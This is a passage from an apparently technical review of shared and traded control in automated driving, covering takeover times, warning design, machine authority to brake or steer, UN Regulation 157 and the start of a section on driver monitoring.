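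A 1994 accident at Nagoya, Japan, shows how dangerous an unresolved conflict between pilot and autopilot can be. Inagaki recounts that the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning the landing, then tried to land anyway. The autopilot treated the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger command to climb. The pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

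### The debate between Abbink and de Winter

Joost de Winter, Bastiaan Petermeijer and David Abbink argued about shared control in front of their students for ten years before publishing the debate in 2022. Abbink defends haptic shared control, and de Winter defends traded control, which includes supervision and standby. Petermeijer looks for common ground. The debate starts from six pitfalls of automation, which Abbink blames on traded control.

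| Pitfall | Abbink on shared control | De Winter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Poor awareness of the traffic or of the automation's mode | Forces on the wheel keep the driver informed | Drivers can't always feel them, so they may not know whether the system is on |
| Loss of skill | The driver keeps practising | Physical guidance can hamper the learning of movements |
| Too little work, then suddenly too much | The driver always has something to do | Systems on sale need status lights and hands-on warnings, which add work |
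| Behavioural adaptation | It still occurs, but design can counter it | Drivers in one simulator study averaged 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 without |
| Misuse, or relying on automation too much | The driver feels its limits and can't let go | Serious crashes are rare, and automation also saves lives |
| Disuse, or rejecting automation that would help | Continuous forces replace irritating alerts | Conflicting forces annoy drivers, who may switch the system off |

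Abbink starts from the premise that cars will need human input for a long time, because automation that works in some places is much easier to achieve than automation that works everywhere. An aircraft took off, flew and landed automatically in 1947, yet airliners still carry two pilots. Driverless taxis have spread since the debate was published, but most privately owned cars with automation still need a supervisor, so the premise holds for them.

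Abbink then argues that the success of traded control in aviation doesn't carry over to cars. Airlines select and train their pilots, who work in pairs, follow strict procedures and usually have more time to respond. Drivers have none of these advantages. Engineers can use the same software to trade control with the driver or to share it, so Abbink concludes that they should choose sharing for as long as the driver is responsible for the automation's failures. Once manufacturers accept that responsibility, he too prefers traded control.

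The most striking evidence for Abbink's position comes from a 2008 simulator study led by Flemisch, in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all those with traded control left the road. De Winter objects that a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment, with a driver who doesn't know the system's limits, must be rare. This is a fair objection to estimating crashes from the study, but it doesn't affect the finding about the miss rate, which is that a driver who is already steering is far more likely to correct such a failure when it happens.

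De Winter also considers the everyday benefits of shared control too small to matter. On a narrow simulated road, drivers were on average 8.7 centimetres from the middle of the lane when steering by hand and 7.4 with guidance. An automatic controller can keep the car in its lane better alone. But Abbink recommends shared control to keep the driver ready for failures, not for its precision, and a test of ordinary lane keeping can't show whether it does that.

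The strongest evidence for de Winter's view concerns emergency steering. In a 2020 simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the automation was supposed to steer around a pedestrian. With traded control, it cut the driver off from the steering. With shared control, drivers caused some collisions by resisting or failing to follow correct guidance, but they could also prevent some when the automation steered towards oncoming traffic. From these results, de Winter estimated the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into traffic in the rest. Traded control would lead to 10 collisions, shared control with strong guidance to 55, and shared control with weak guidance to 228. Traded control would still lead to the fewest collisions if the automation were right only 75% of the time.

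These figures cover only emergencies. If the automation also swerved needlessly ten times for every real emergency, and one in ten of those swerves caused a collision, traded control would have 1,000 collisions on top of the 10 already counted. Drivers with shared control could prevent many of the extra collisions by holding the wheel. The comparison therefore supports automatic steering only if needless swerves are extremely rare.

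Abbink and De Winter also disagree about whether automatic emergency braking belongs in the debate. Abbink leaves it out because it acts only when the driver can no longer prevent the collision, and because nobody accelerates hard and relies on the system to brake. De Winter counts it as successful traded control and accuses Abbink of using a definition to exclude a counterexample. The driver's behaviour matters more than the definition. Drivers with emergency braking still have every reason to drive, so its success is weak evidence that people can supervise a car that steers itself.

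Petermeijer criticises both Abbink and De Winter. Abbink has little evidence that drivers with their hands on the wheel also keep their minds on driving. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, some drivers hit obstacles even though they had their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel. De Winter's point that human error causes most crashes is weak because the law makes drivers responsible for nearly everything a properly working car does.

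Petermeijer also worked on a test-track comparison of traded and shared control, in which the same software guided a car uncomfortably close past a parked one. With traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over. With shared control, they could correct the car's path while the automation stayed on, but they had to push against the wheel. Both could be annoying, but the drivers preferred shared control.

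Both sides agree that the better choice depends on how complex the surroundings are for the automation. On a simple road, the car can detect trouble early and give the driver plenty of time to take over, which favours traded control. In moderately complex traffic, failures come with little warning, so it helps if the driver is already steering. In the most complex traffic, such as a crowded city centre, even shared control may have to give way to manual driving. These ranges are a hypothesis, and de Winter and colleagues expect them to shift as software improves. The hypothesis still counts against door-to-door systems that steer through city streets while the driver only watches, unless their software makes those streets simple for the automation.

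### What owners say about cooperative steering

Some cars on sale already have a mild form of shared steering. Their lane centring, which steers the car along the middle of its lane, stays on while the driver steers within the lane. A study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, examined whether owners of these cooperative systems are more ready to intervene (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024, *Design intent gets lost in translation*).

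The researchers surveyed 1,260 American owners of Ford, Nissan/Infiniti, General Motors and Tesla vehicles online between August 2023 and March 2024, with about equal numbers in each group. The Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative, whereas the other two stopped centring the car when the driver steered. Owners had to use their system at least sometimes and find three pieces of information on a picture of its display.

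Owners then watched three videos of their system driving on a motorway. In the first, the road was empty. In the second, the car overtook a pickup and trailer that were touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer had also been weaving in and out of their lane. After each video, owners said whether they would steer to one side and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

When passing the steady pickup, owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep both hands off the wheel (95% confidence interval 9% to 61%). With the weaving pickup, they were 48% less likely (22% to 67%). These intervals are wide, so the size of the difference is uncertain. On the empty road, the groups did not clearly differ. Cooperative owners were also 26% to 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side, depending on the video.

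Few people in either group chose to keep their hands off the wheel. Averaged across brands, about 9% of owners without cooperative steering did so for the steady pickup, compared with 5.5% of those with it. For the weaving pickup, the shares were 10% and 5%, so the 48% reduction amounts to about five owners in a hundred.

In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that drivers may hesitate to steer if they have to reactivate the system repeatedly. Knowledge of the design can't explain much of the difference, because most owners of all four makes believed their system stayed on. The answers may also reflect who buys which car. Mueller and colleagues adjusted for how often owners drove hands-free in general, but the four systems differ in other ways, such as how strongly the wheel resists the driver.

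Self-reports can't show what these owners would do after an hour on the motorway. Someone answering questions about a video is already paying attention and has time to choose the responsible answer. The survey didn't measure how quickly people notice a weaving trailer or how well they steer. To measure that, researchers would have to assign drivers at random to two versions of the same car and record how they respond. Owners also may not want to steer more, since 66% to 76% of each group said they preferred to let the system handle things on its own.

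### Changing the division during the drive

A car can also move between these divisions as conditions change. In adaptive allocation, a rule determines when a function passes from person to machine or back. Inagaki distinguishes three kinds of rule:

- An event triggers the change, for example when the car reaches roadworks. This is the simplest kind, but it treats a rested driver and an exhausted one alike.
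- A measurement triggers it, such as a change in heart rate or in the size of the pupils. This suits the individual, but the change comes only after the driver is already under strain, and some people dislike being monitored.
- A model of the driver predicts overload before it happens. This could give the earliest warning, but only if the model represents the driver well.

People may also trigger the change themselves. In a 1991 laboratory experiment that Inagaki describes, participants managed a second task more efficiently when they could choose when to automate the first. Other experiments supported letting the computer decide. Tired participants often left the automation off when they were supposed to use it, and letting people choose worked less well when their workload rose suddenly. William Rouse, who helped to develop adaptive automation in the 1970s, pointed out that people who need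 help most have little attention to spare to ask for it.

Switching control between driver and automation too often is also harmful. In an experiment that alternated a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, very short cycles disrupted performance. People may also misjudge which condition triggered a change and be surprised by what the automation does. A car that handed the steering back to the driver at every worn lane marking would have both problems, so a designer should set a minimum time between changes and make each change obvious.

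### Acting without the driver's consent

Many engineers hold that a person should always have final authority over automation. Inagaki tested this principle on the case of an aircraft whose engine fails during take-off. The pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue if it is above it. Close to V1, they have only a second or two to recognise the failure, decide and act.

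Inagaki's model includes false alarms, misunderstandings by the pilots, and the consequences of wrong or late decisions. Under the model, the pilots should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. Very close to V1, the computer should have authority if the pilots might hesitate. In between, who should decide depends on the situation. Inagaki also considered a clearer display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". In experiments, decisions were less accurate with this change alone than with a transfer of authority.

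Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, extend the analysis to cars. In their first case, the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. The car can warn the driver or brake by itself:

chance that a warning prevents the crash = *d* × *n* × *r*

chance that automatic braking prevents it = *d* × *n*

Here *d* is the chance that the car detects the danger, *n* the chance that it recognises that the driver isn't braking, and *r* the chance that the driver responds to a warning in time. Since *r* can't exceed 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many of these crashes as a warning does. With *d* at 0.95, *n* at 0.99 and *r* at 0.7, a warning prevents 66% of them and automatic braking prevents 94%.

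False alarms can make a warning safer than automatic braking. Both designs have them equally often, but needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning is mostly a nuisance. Suppose the car checks 100,000 safe situations for every real emergency and wrongly detects danger in 1 of 10,000. With automatic braking, it then brakes needlessly about ten times per emergency. If 1 in 100 of these causes a collision, automatic braking adds 0.1 collisions per emergency but prevents 0.28 more than a warning would. If false alarms were three times as common, it would add 0.3, and the warning would be slightly better.

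In the second case, the driver is about to change lane into the path of a faster car. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish hard protection, which ignores the driver's steering for a moment, from soft protection, which stiffens the wheel but lets the driver override it by pushing harder. Hard protection prevents more of these collisions. But the car has to infer the driver's intention early, for example from glances at the mirror, and may wrongly block a safe manoeuvre that soft protection would let the driver complete.

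In simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to accept hard protection that stopped them from changing lanes. The software never made a mistake, so drivers on real roads might be less tolerant of both kinds of intervention. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept automation that does what they have failed to do than automation that stops them from doing what they want.

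The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicle under control in all circumstances, and Inagaki and Sheridan note that a strict reading would rule out any automatic action without the driver's consent. The driver would then keep authority even when there is no time to use it. The case for automatic action is strongest when there are only seconds to respond, the danger is easy to recognise and the driver has done nothing. It is weaker when the driver is deliberately doing something that the software classifies as wrong, because the driver may have seen something the sensors did not detect.

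### A stopped car on an unlit road

Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h at night, and another car has broken down in its lane without lights. A driver can recognise the stopped car from 80 metres. Braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, takes 45 metres, which leaves 1.4 seconds to react.

Under supervision, the driver is unharmed if the automation detects the stopped car and brakes. If it doesn't, a driver who waits one second for it to brake has only 0.4 seconds left to react.

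When the driver is on standby, much depends on whether the automation detects anything ahead. If it detects an unidentified object 150 metres away, it can issue a takeover request six seconds before the car would reach the object, and it should start slowing down at once. If it detects nothing, it issues no request, and a driver who is reading hits the stopped car at full speed.

With shared control of both steering and speed, the driver is already looking ahead with a foot on the pedal. The pedal pushes back early if the automation detects the stopped car; otherwise the driver has to brake without that cue. If the driver swerves instead, the lane-keeping torque at first pulls the wheel back towards the car, so the torque has to fade quickly when the driver resists.

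With automated backup, the driver should brake as in any other car. If the driver does nothing and the backup starts braking 0.8 seconds before impact, a threshold that Abbink mentions, the car has 20 metres left and still hits the obstacle at 67 km/h. If the backup starts two seconds before impact, the car stops in time. But the earlier it brakes, the more often it will do so when the driver was just about to steer round the obstacle.

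A car without a driver must never go faster than its sensors allow. If it can reliably detect a dark car from 60 metres and needs half a second to react, 90 km/h is just slow enough for it to stop in time. If rain cuts that distance to 40 metres, it has to slow to about 73 km/h.

The table uses invented numbers to estimate how many collisions would occur if each design met such a car 100,000 times. In the first three rows, the driving automation is assumed to miss 100 of the stopped cars without giving any warning.

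| Division | Who misses what | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Drivers miss 1 in 4 of the 100 failures | 25 |
| Standby | Drivers miss 9 in 10 of the 100 failures | 90 |
| Shared control | Drivers miss 1 in 10 of the 100 failures | 10 |
| Automated backup | Drivers overlook 200 cars; the backup misses 1 in 10 of these | 20 |
| No driver | Better sensors overlook 10 cars | 10 |

Supervision is safer than backup here only if drivers miss fewer than 1 in 5 of the automation's failures. The estimate for shared control assumes that Abbink is right about how ready its drivers are. If they missed as many failures as supervising drivers do, shared control would lose its advantage. Better detection doesn't necessarily favour handing over the driving. If engineers improved the automation so that it missed only 10 cars, and supervising drivers then missed half of these, supervision would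 lead to 5 collisions. If the same improvement reduced the backup's misses from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, backup would lead to only 2.

Supervision is reasonable if failures leave the driver several seconds to respond and the maker has evidence that its customers keep watching. Standby requires a car that detects nearly all its own failures, announces them early and can stop safely if nobody responds. Shared control suits roads where the automation's limits are hard to define and trouble develops quickly, if driver and automation usually steer towards the same place. Backup works best for dangers that are easy to recognise and have one obvious remedy, such as braking. Doing without a driver makes sense where the maker can restrict the roads, speeds and weather until the remaining failures are acceptably rare. On the unlit road, a maker whose software still fails to detect dark cars should leave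 the driving to the driver and use the software as a backup.

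## Designing the return of control to the driver

A driver on standby may be reading when the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, so the designer has to plan how that driver will resume driving. *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) sorts changes of control by who starts them and who drives afterwards. Drivers who decide to take the wheel are usually prepared, but those who receive a takeover request may not be, and most simulator experiments on the return of control examine this second case. After a silent failure, drivers get no request and have to start the change themselves.

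### From the signal to steady driving

Suppose a driver is using a tablet when the takeover request sounds. The driver has to look up, put the tablet down, and move hands and feet to the controls, while also understanding the scene and choosing between braking and steering. After starting to act, the driver still has to steady the car's course and speed.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, measured some of these steps in a driving simulator, where drivers received a request to take over either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. The table combines their average braking and steering times with the glance and hand times that Gold and Bengler published in 2014 for the same two warning times. The last figure comes from experiments led by Natasha Merat, which Lu and de Winter summarise.

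| Step | Average time after the request |
|---|---|
| Eyes reach the road | 0.7 to 0.9 seconds |
| Hands touch the wheel | 1.5 to 1.8 seconds |
| Driver understands the scene | Not directly visible |
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 to 3.1 seconds |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 to 3.7 seconds |
| Control is stable again | About 40 seconds |

Some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, and others measure it up to the first deliberate input. Gold and colleagues count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal is 10% down. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) prefer the second definition. They cite two studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly changed between situations,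 perhaps because reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex. A measure that is nearly the same in easy and hard situations can't show whether a driver is ready for a hard one.

Automation that switches off at the first touch of the wheel may also leave nobody driving for a moment. With the seven-second warning, the average times for touching the wheel and for braking are 1.3 seconds apart, and a car at 120 km/h covers 43 metres in that time. It is safer for the automation to keep driving until the driver steers or brakes on purpose.

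Because of the 40 seconds, a designer shouldn't schedule a handover just before a busy interchange, where the driver would have to merge while still settling in. But not every request has to come 40 seconds early, since a car can wander a little in its lane without hitting anything.

### Short warnings and unhurried takeovers

In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, 32 BMW employees let the car drive at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while they did a visual task on a screen. The experimenters told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the takeover request sounded just as the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash in the driver's own lane. A separate group drove the same route by hand and received no warning.

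Drivers given five seconds to take over braked after 2.06 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds braked after 3.10. The seven-second group therefore spent about half of the two extra seconds deciding and kept the other half for the manoeuvre. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lane, which caused no collisions because the middle lane was empty.

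Other researchers often use seven seconds as the standard warning time, and Lu and de Winter report it as Gold's recommended minimum. The experiment gives little evidence that seven seconds is enough. Drivers with that warning braked and swerved about three times as hard as those who had been driving by hand. Their peak acceleration averaged 5.7 metres per second squared, compared with 1.8 for the manual drivers. The groups were small (13 and 8 drivers after exclusions), but the difference was large.

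Most returns of control need not be emergencies. A car that can drive itself only on motorways can plan the handover, because its map shows where the exit is. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied planned requests to take over, with no danger and no time pressure. Their 26 participants either monitored the automation or read a newspaper. At a simulated 70 mph, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). They were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading a newspaper.

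The driver who took 25.7 seconds may have been able to respond faster. When nothing is urgent, people finish the sentence they are reading, fold the paper and adjust the seat. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues put the median difference between unhurried and urgent takeovers at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver was doing. Eriksson warns against using experiments on emergencies to set the warning time for a planned exit. A driver who gets seven seconds for a routine handover may brake harshly or swerve, which would be excusable with a crash ahead but endangers other road users when the road is clear.

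The requests in this experiment came every 30 to 45 seconds, so participants expected the next one. A driver who hasn't heard a request for an hour might well take longer to respond.

### What lengthens a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down for a minute before handing over control.

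The researchers fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each circumstance matters when the others stay the same. Their baseline is an urgent, audible request at Level 3 or above. The driver is looking at something other than the road but holding nothing, and has no other road users to consider. "Urgent" means that a collision is at most eight seconds away, or that the experimenters asked for the fastest possible response.

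| Circumstance | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| Driver is supervising (Level 2) | 1.62 seconds |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 seconds |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| Driver must consider other road users | 2.58 seconds |
| Request has no sound | 2.66 seconds |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| Medium urgency, such as 8 to 15 seconds to a collision | 2.75 seconds |
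| Low urgency | 3.43 seconds |

Holding a device lengthens the takeover time by 26%, and having to consider other road users lengthens it by 20%. These effects multiply, so a driver with a phone in hand and traffic alongside would take about 3.25 seconds on average to take over, even in an emergency.

Urgency has the largest effect on takeover time, and it works through motivation as much as ability, since drivers who have more time use more time. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger, and Zhang and colleagues advise designers not to treat a low average as a goal in itself. They found no consistent effect of age. Older drivers may react more slowly but also take the wheel sooner out of caution.

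Real drivers are probably slower to take over than these averages suggest. In experiments that compared a first takeover with a second, people were about a second faster the second time, and many studies average over repeated trials. Researchers also left out of the mean any trial in which the participant did not respond. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, but those takeovers were by test drivers whose job is to watch the road, so they are a poor basis for predicting how quickly a customer watching a film would respond.

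### A stopped vehicle four seconds away

A car is travelling at 70 mph, or 31.3 metres per second. The vehicle ahead swerves, revealing a stopped vehicle 125 metres away, which the car will reach in four seconds. The takeover request sounds at once. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, takes 61 metres. That leaves 64 metres, so the driver has two seconds to look up, understand the situation, decide what to do and start braking.

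The table shows what happens if the automation keeps its speed until the driver brakes. With ten seconds' warning, the stopped vehicle is 313 metres away and the driver has eight seconds to start braking.

| Time until the driver brakes | Four-second warning | Ten-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2.06 seconds (average in the five-second group of Gold and colleagues) | Hits it at about 10 km/h | Stops 187 metres short |
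| 2.72 seconds (mean of all averages in Zhang and colleagues) | Hits it at 66 km/h | Stops 167 metres short |
| 3.25 seconds (phone in hand, traffic alongside) | Hits it at 88 km/h | Stops 150 metres short |
| 9 seconds (a slow driver) | Hits it at 113 km/h | Hits it at 79 km/h |

With four seconds' warning, even a driver who is quick by the standards of these experiments doesn't quite stop in time. The ten-second warning would save nearly everyone, but the car can't give it. The vehicle ahead blocks the sensors' view of the obstacle until it moves out of the way, and even with a clear view, few sensors would reliably recognise a stopped car at 313 metres. Other vehicles or a traffic centre could provide such a warning.

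In this case, the car should brake automatically rather than ask the driver to take over. If it detects the stopped vehicle at 125 metres and needs half a second to react, it can stop with 48 metres to spare. Automatic braking is therefore the better response to dangers that appear within a few seconds, and takeover requests are useful mainly for limits that the car can predict.

### Why the slow drivers matter

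Even a long warning can fail if the designer bases it on the average driver. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which younger drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 1.79 seconds. Most takeover times are short, with a long tail of slow ones, which is roughly the shape of a log-normal distribution. If these drivers' times followed that distribution, about 26 in 1,000 would need more than the eight seconds that the ten-second warning leaves them.

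Suppose another group has the same average but a standard deviation of only 1 second. About 1 in 1,000 would be too late. The more variable group would have about 25 times as many crashes, but a designer who looked only at the averages would see no difference between the two.

In the crash-rate formula, the miss rate for announced failures is the share of drivers who respond too slowly. The warning would have to come almost 16 seconds ahead to cut the first group's miss rate to 1 in 1,000, and about 26 seconds ahead to cut it to 1 in 100,000. These figures overstate how slow people would be in an emergency, because the readers in that experiment were in no danger. But a smooth curve doesn't account for drivers who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from such extreme cases, and conclude that their data can't be used to determine a safe warning time.

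### When no request comes

All of these times are measured from a request to take over. After a silent failure, the driver first has to discover that something is wrong. In the 2019 simulator experiment by Louw and colleagues, drivers who had been doing a puzzle were slower to recover from a silent failure. Merat and Louw suspect that these drivers' gaze was erratic because they were looking for information on both the road and a dashboard display. The display showed whether the automation was on or off, but not why the car was drifting.

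A more informative display might help. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, simulated displays that overlay information on the driver's view of the road. One drew labelled boxes around the objects the car had detected, and another drew a green line along the path it planned to take. A third showed both, and a control group saw neither. Each of the 48 participants then experienced six failures of the automation in a city, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. No alarm sounded, but the box around the hazard was missing or the green line ran straight through it.

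Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness highest, 0.61 points above the control group (the average rating was 5.2). Adding the planned path to the boxes lowered the rating, perhaps because there was more to look at. Drivers with better awareness were more likely to take over, but the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. In 32 of the 218 events analysed, nobody took over. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Darkness and hidden hazards had clearer effects, making takeovers rarer and later.

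The measure of success was also lenient. The simulator paused as soon as a driver steered or braked, so Wang and colleagues did not test whether the car would have missed the pedestrian. Drivers took over on average 1.1 seconds before the collision would have occurred. At 50 km/h, a driver braking at 8 metres per second squared must start at least 0.9 seconds before impact to stop in time, so many of the later responses would probably have failed.

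Both displays that showed a planned path raised drivers' trust, by 16 and 21 points on a scale where ratings ran from 0 to 91. The researchers count this as a strength of showing the car's intentions. That is doubtful when the car has just failed six times, because drivers may monitor it less closely as their trust grows.

Displays of this kind can't help a driver who is reading while on standby, because the driver must already have seen a pedestrian to notice that the pedestrian has no box. The missing box could prompt a driver who is watching the road but expects the car to brake, as the drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments apparently did.

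### Sounds, vibrations and staged alerts

A takeover request has to reach drivers who are looking elsewhere, so a dashboard light alone is not enough. Zhang and colleagues found that, in the few experiments that directly compared types of request, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual. Signals that also indicate where the danger is did not shorten the average takeover time. They might improve what the driver does next, which takeover time doesn't measure.

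Combining signals generally works best. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) describes an experiment by Yun and Yang in which a request with sound, light and vibration gave the best overall performance and a light alone gave the worst. But a loud signal can distract. Lu and de Winter cite one study in which a beep made driving worse and another in which adding sound to a visual warning made people respond faster. Designers should therefore test how well people drive after the signal as well as how quickly they react.

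The signals can also come in stages. For a motorway exit, the car might show a countdown a minute ahead, sound a chime at 20 seconds, and add vibration and a spoken instruction at 10 seconds. Drivers can then finish what they are doing, and only those who haven't responded get the unpleasant alarm. In the experiments Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers took over about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request.

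At an early stage, the car could request less than a full takeover. Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, tested requests to monitor the car instead of driving it, and compared monitoring with hands on the wheel to monitoring with the eyes alone. A car that might not be able to handle roadworks two kilometres ahead could use such a request to get the driver looking at the road before it needs help. But the driver then has to know whether to rest, watch or drive, which creates new opportunities for mode errors.

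Pandey tried to keep drivers informed without interrupting them. Participants played a game on a screen while an automated car drove, and some felt patterns of vibration that represented events on the road. This group answered more questions about the traffic correctly, looked up less often, and played about as well as the others. Pandey did not have participants take over, so the result doesn't show that the vibrations would have helped them drive any better. Looking up less could even be a disadvantage if something happened that had no vibration pattern.

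### Predicting whether the driver is ready

No single warning time suits all drivers and situations. Recommendations from the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare range from 5 to 15 seconds, and in one study older people preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15. But if a request to take over comes long before drivers can see a reason for it, they may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

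Liang and colleagues propose that the car calculate the warning time for each request:

warning time = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer covers the manoeuvre and errors in the predicted takeover time. In the studies compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended warning times left another 6 seconds. Suppose the car predicts that a driver will need 3 seconds to take over, adds 6, and gives 9 seconds' warning of a stopped vehicle. If the driver takes 8 seconds, only 1 second is left for the manoeuvre, and the car hits the stopped vehicle at 79 km/h. The buffer therefore has to reflect how wrong the prediction can be, which an average from past experiments does not show.

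The car could predict the takeover time from steering and pedal sensors, cameras that follow the driver's gaze, wearable heart-rate monitors, and its own information about the traffic. Liang and colleagues consider the evidence strongest for the driver's physical readiness and for features of the road and the automation. They are inconsistent about gaze, describing it in one place as ready for use in cars but classing the evidence in another as still emerging. Heart rate and similar signals are less reliable because movement disturbs them.

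A takeover also depends on the hazard, so even a system that read the driver's state perfectly would miss much of what matters. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), drivers took over for either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or performing a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeover more than the task did, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. Skin, heart and brain measurements showed no equally clear pattern. Neither task took drivers' eyes off the road the way a film would, so the experiment probably understates the effect of distraction.

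A prediction is easiest to use when the car has time to act on it. If the driver is holding a laptop five kilometres before the exit, the car can prompt the driver to put it away. If the driver seems to be asleep, the car can sound an alarm well before the exit. When a vehicle ahead swerves and reveals an obstacle, the prediction can no longer change the warning time, but it may still help the car decide to brake without waiting for the driver.

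### What the car does if nobody responds

UN Regulation No. 157, which the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted in 2020, sets out what a Level 3 lane-keeping system for motorways must do when it needs the driver. The first version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The procedure works like this:

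1. The car issues the demand with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. If it knows of the limit in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must do so early enough to stop before that point without help. For an unexpected limit, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The car keeps driving while it waits, and may slow down.
3. After four seconds at most, the warning must become more insistent and include vibration.
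4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre at once.

At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 to stop when braking at 4 m/s², about 200 in all. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres and needs another 163. At that higher speed, the demand that the driver take over for a known exit must therefore come at least 524 metres ahead, and the automation must be able to drive safely over that whole distance.

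When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or steer by itself without waiting for the driver, as in the example of the stopped vehicle. The regulation also treats a hand on the wheel as weak evidence of attention. If a driver responds to the demand only by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off, for example by checking that the driver is looking at the road.

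The "minimal risk" manoeuvre still carries some risk. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and its occupants may get out into traffic. Suppose drivers fail to respond in time to 26 of every 1,000 requests, and each failure would lead to a crash if the car simply switched off. There would then be 2,600 crashes per 100,000 requests. If the car instead stopped in its lane after each failure, and 1 stop in 200 ended in a collision, there would be 13. Reaching the hard shoulder would reduce the number further, but the car would have to change lanes when its automation is near its limits.

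A minimal risk manoeuvre also needs working brakes, steering and sensors. If a fault in the only forward camera caused the request, the car can't rely on that camera to stop safely. Makers therefore have to duplicate essential parts, which adds to the cost of Level 3.

### Whether a person can be the fallback

Researchers disagree about how much a manufacturer can ask of a driver who has been allowed to look away. Gold and colleagues assume that drivers must remain available as long as automation has limits, so the task is to alert them early enough. Liang and colleagues expect takeovers to be safer and more comfortable if warning times adapt to the driver. The opposing argument is that human response times have no dependable upper limit. Longer warnings reduce the number of drivers who respond too late, but someone who is asleep or having a heart attack won't respond to any of them.

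Critics of Level 3 can also point out that companies testing automated cars have employed trained people to watch the road throughout, whereas Level 3 relies on an untrained customer who may be watching a film. Defenders can answer that a test driver has to catch failures the car gives no warning of, while the customer only has to respond to takeover requests. That answer holds only if the car issues a request nearly every time the driver needs to take over.

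Zhang and colleagues want makers to ensure that drivers have practised taking over, and would ban handheld devices wherever a takeover request could be urgent. They also recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles. These measures would shorten the takeover or lengthen the warning, but they wouldn't guarantee that the driver will respond.

Whether a car can safely return control to the driver depends on what happens if the driver does nothing. If the car can stop safely by itself, the driver only has to continue the journey, and a slow response causes a delay and some risk from the stop. Even someone who needs 25 seconds to respond can drive on after the exit or the roadworks. But if only the driver's response can prevent a crash, the manufacturer is relying on even the slowest driver to respond in time at the least convenient moment, and the experiments do not establish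 a warning time that would make this safe.

As the car gets better at stopping safely on its own, the design approaches Level 4, where no person has to respond. If the car can do this throughout its operational design domain, the maker has little reason to make safety depend on the driver. If it can't, letting the driver look away is hard to justify.

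## Monitoring the driver and keeping attention on the road

A car that depends on its driver to watch the road needs to detect when the driver stops watching. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive. If the driver seems inattentive, the system gives a warning and may eventually slow the car or switch off the automation. In terms of the crash-rate formula, its purpose is to keep the miss rate from rising as failures become rarer.

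### What the sensors detect

| Sensor | What it registers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
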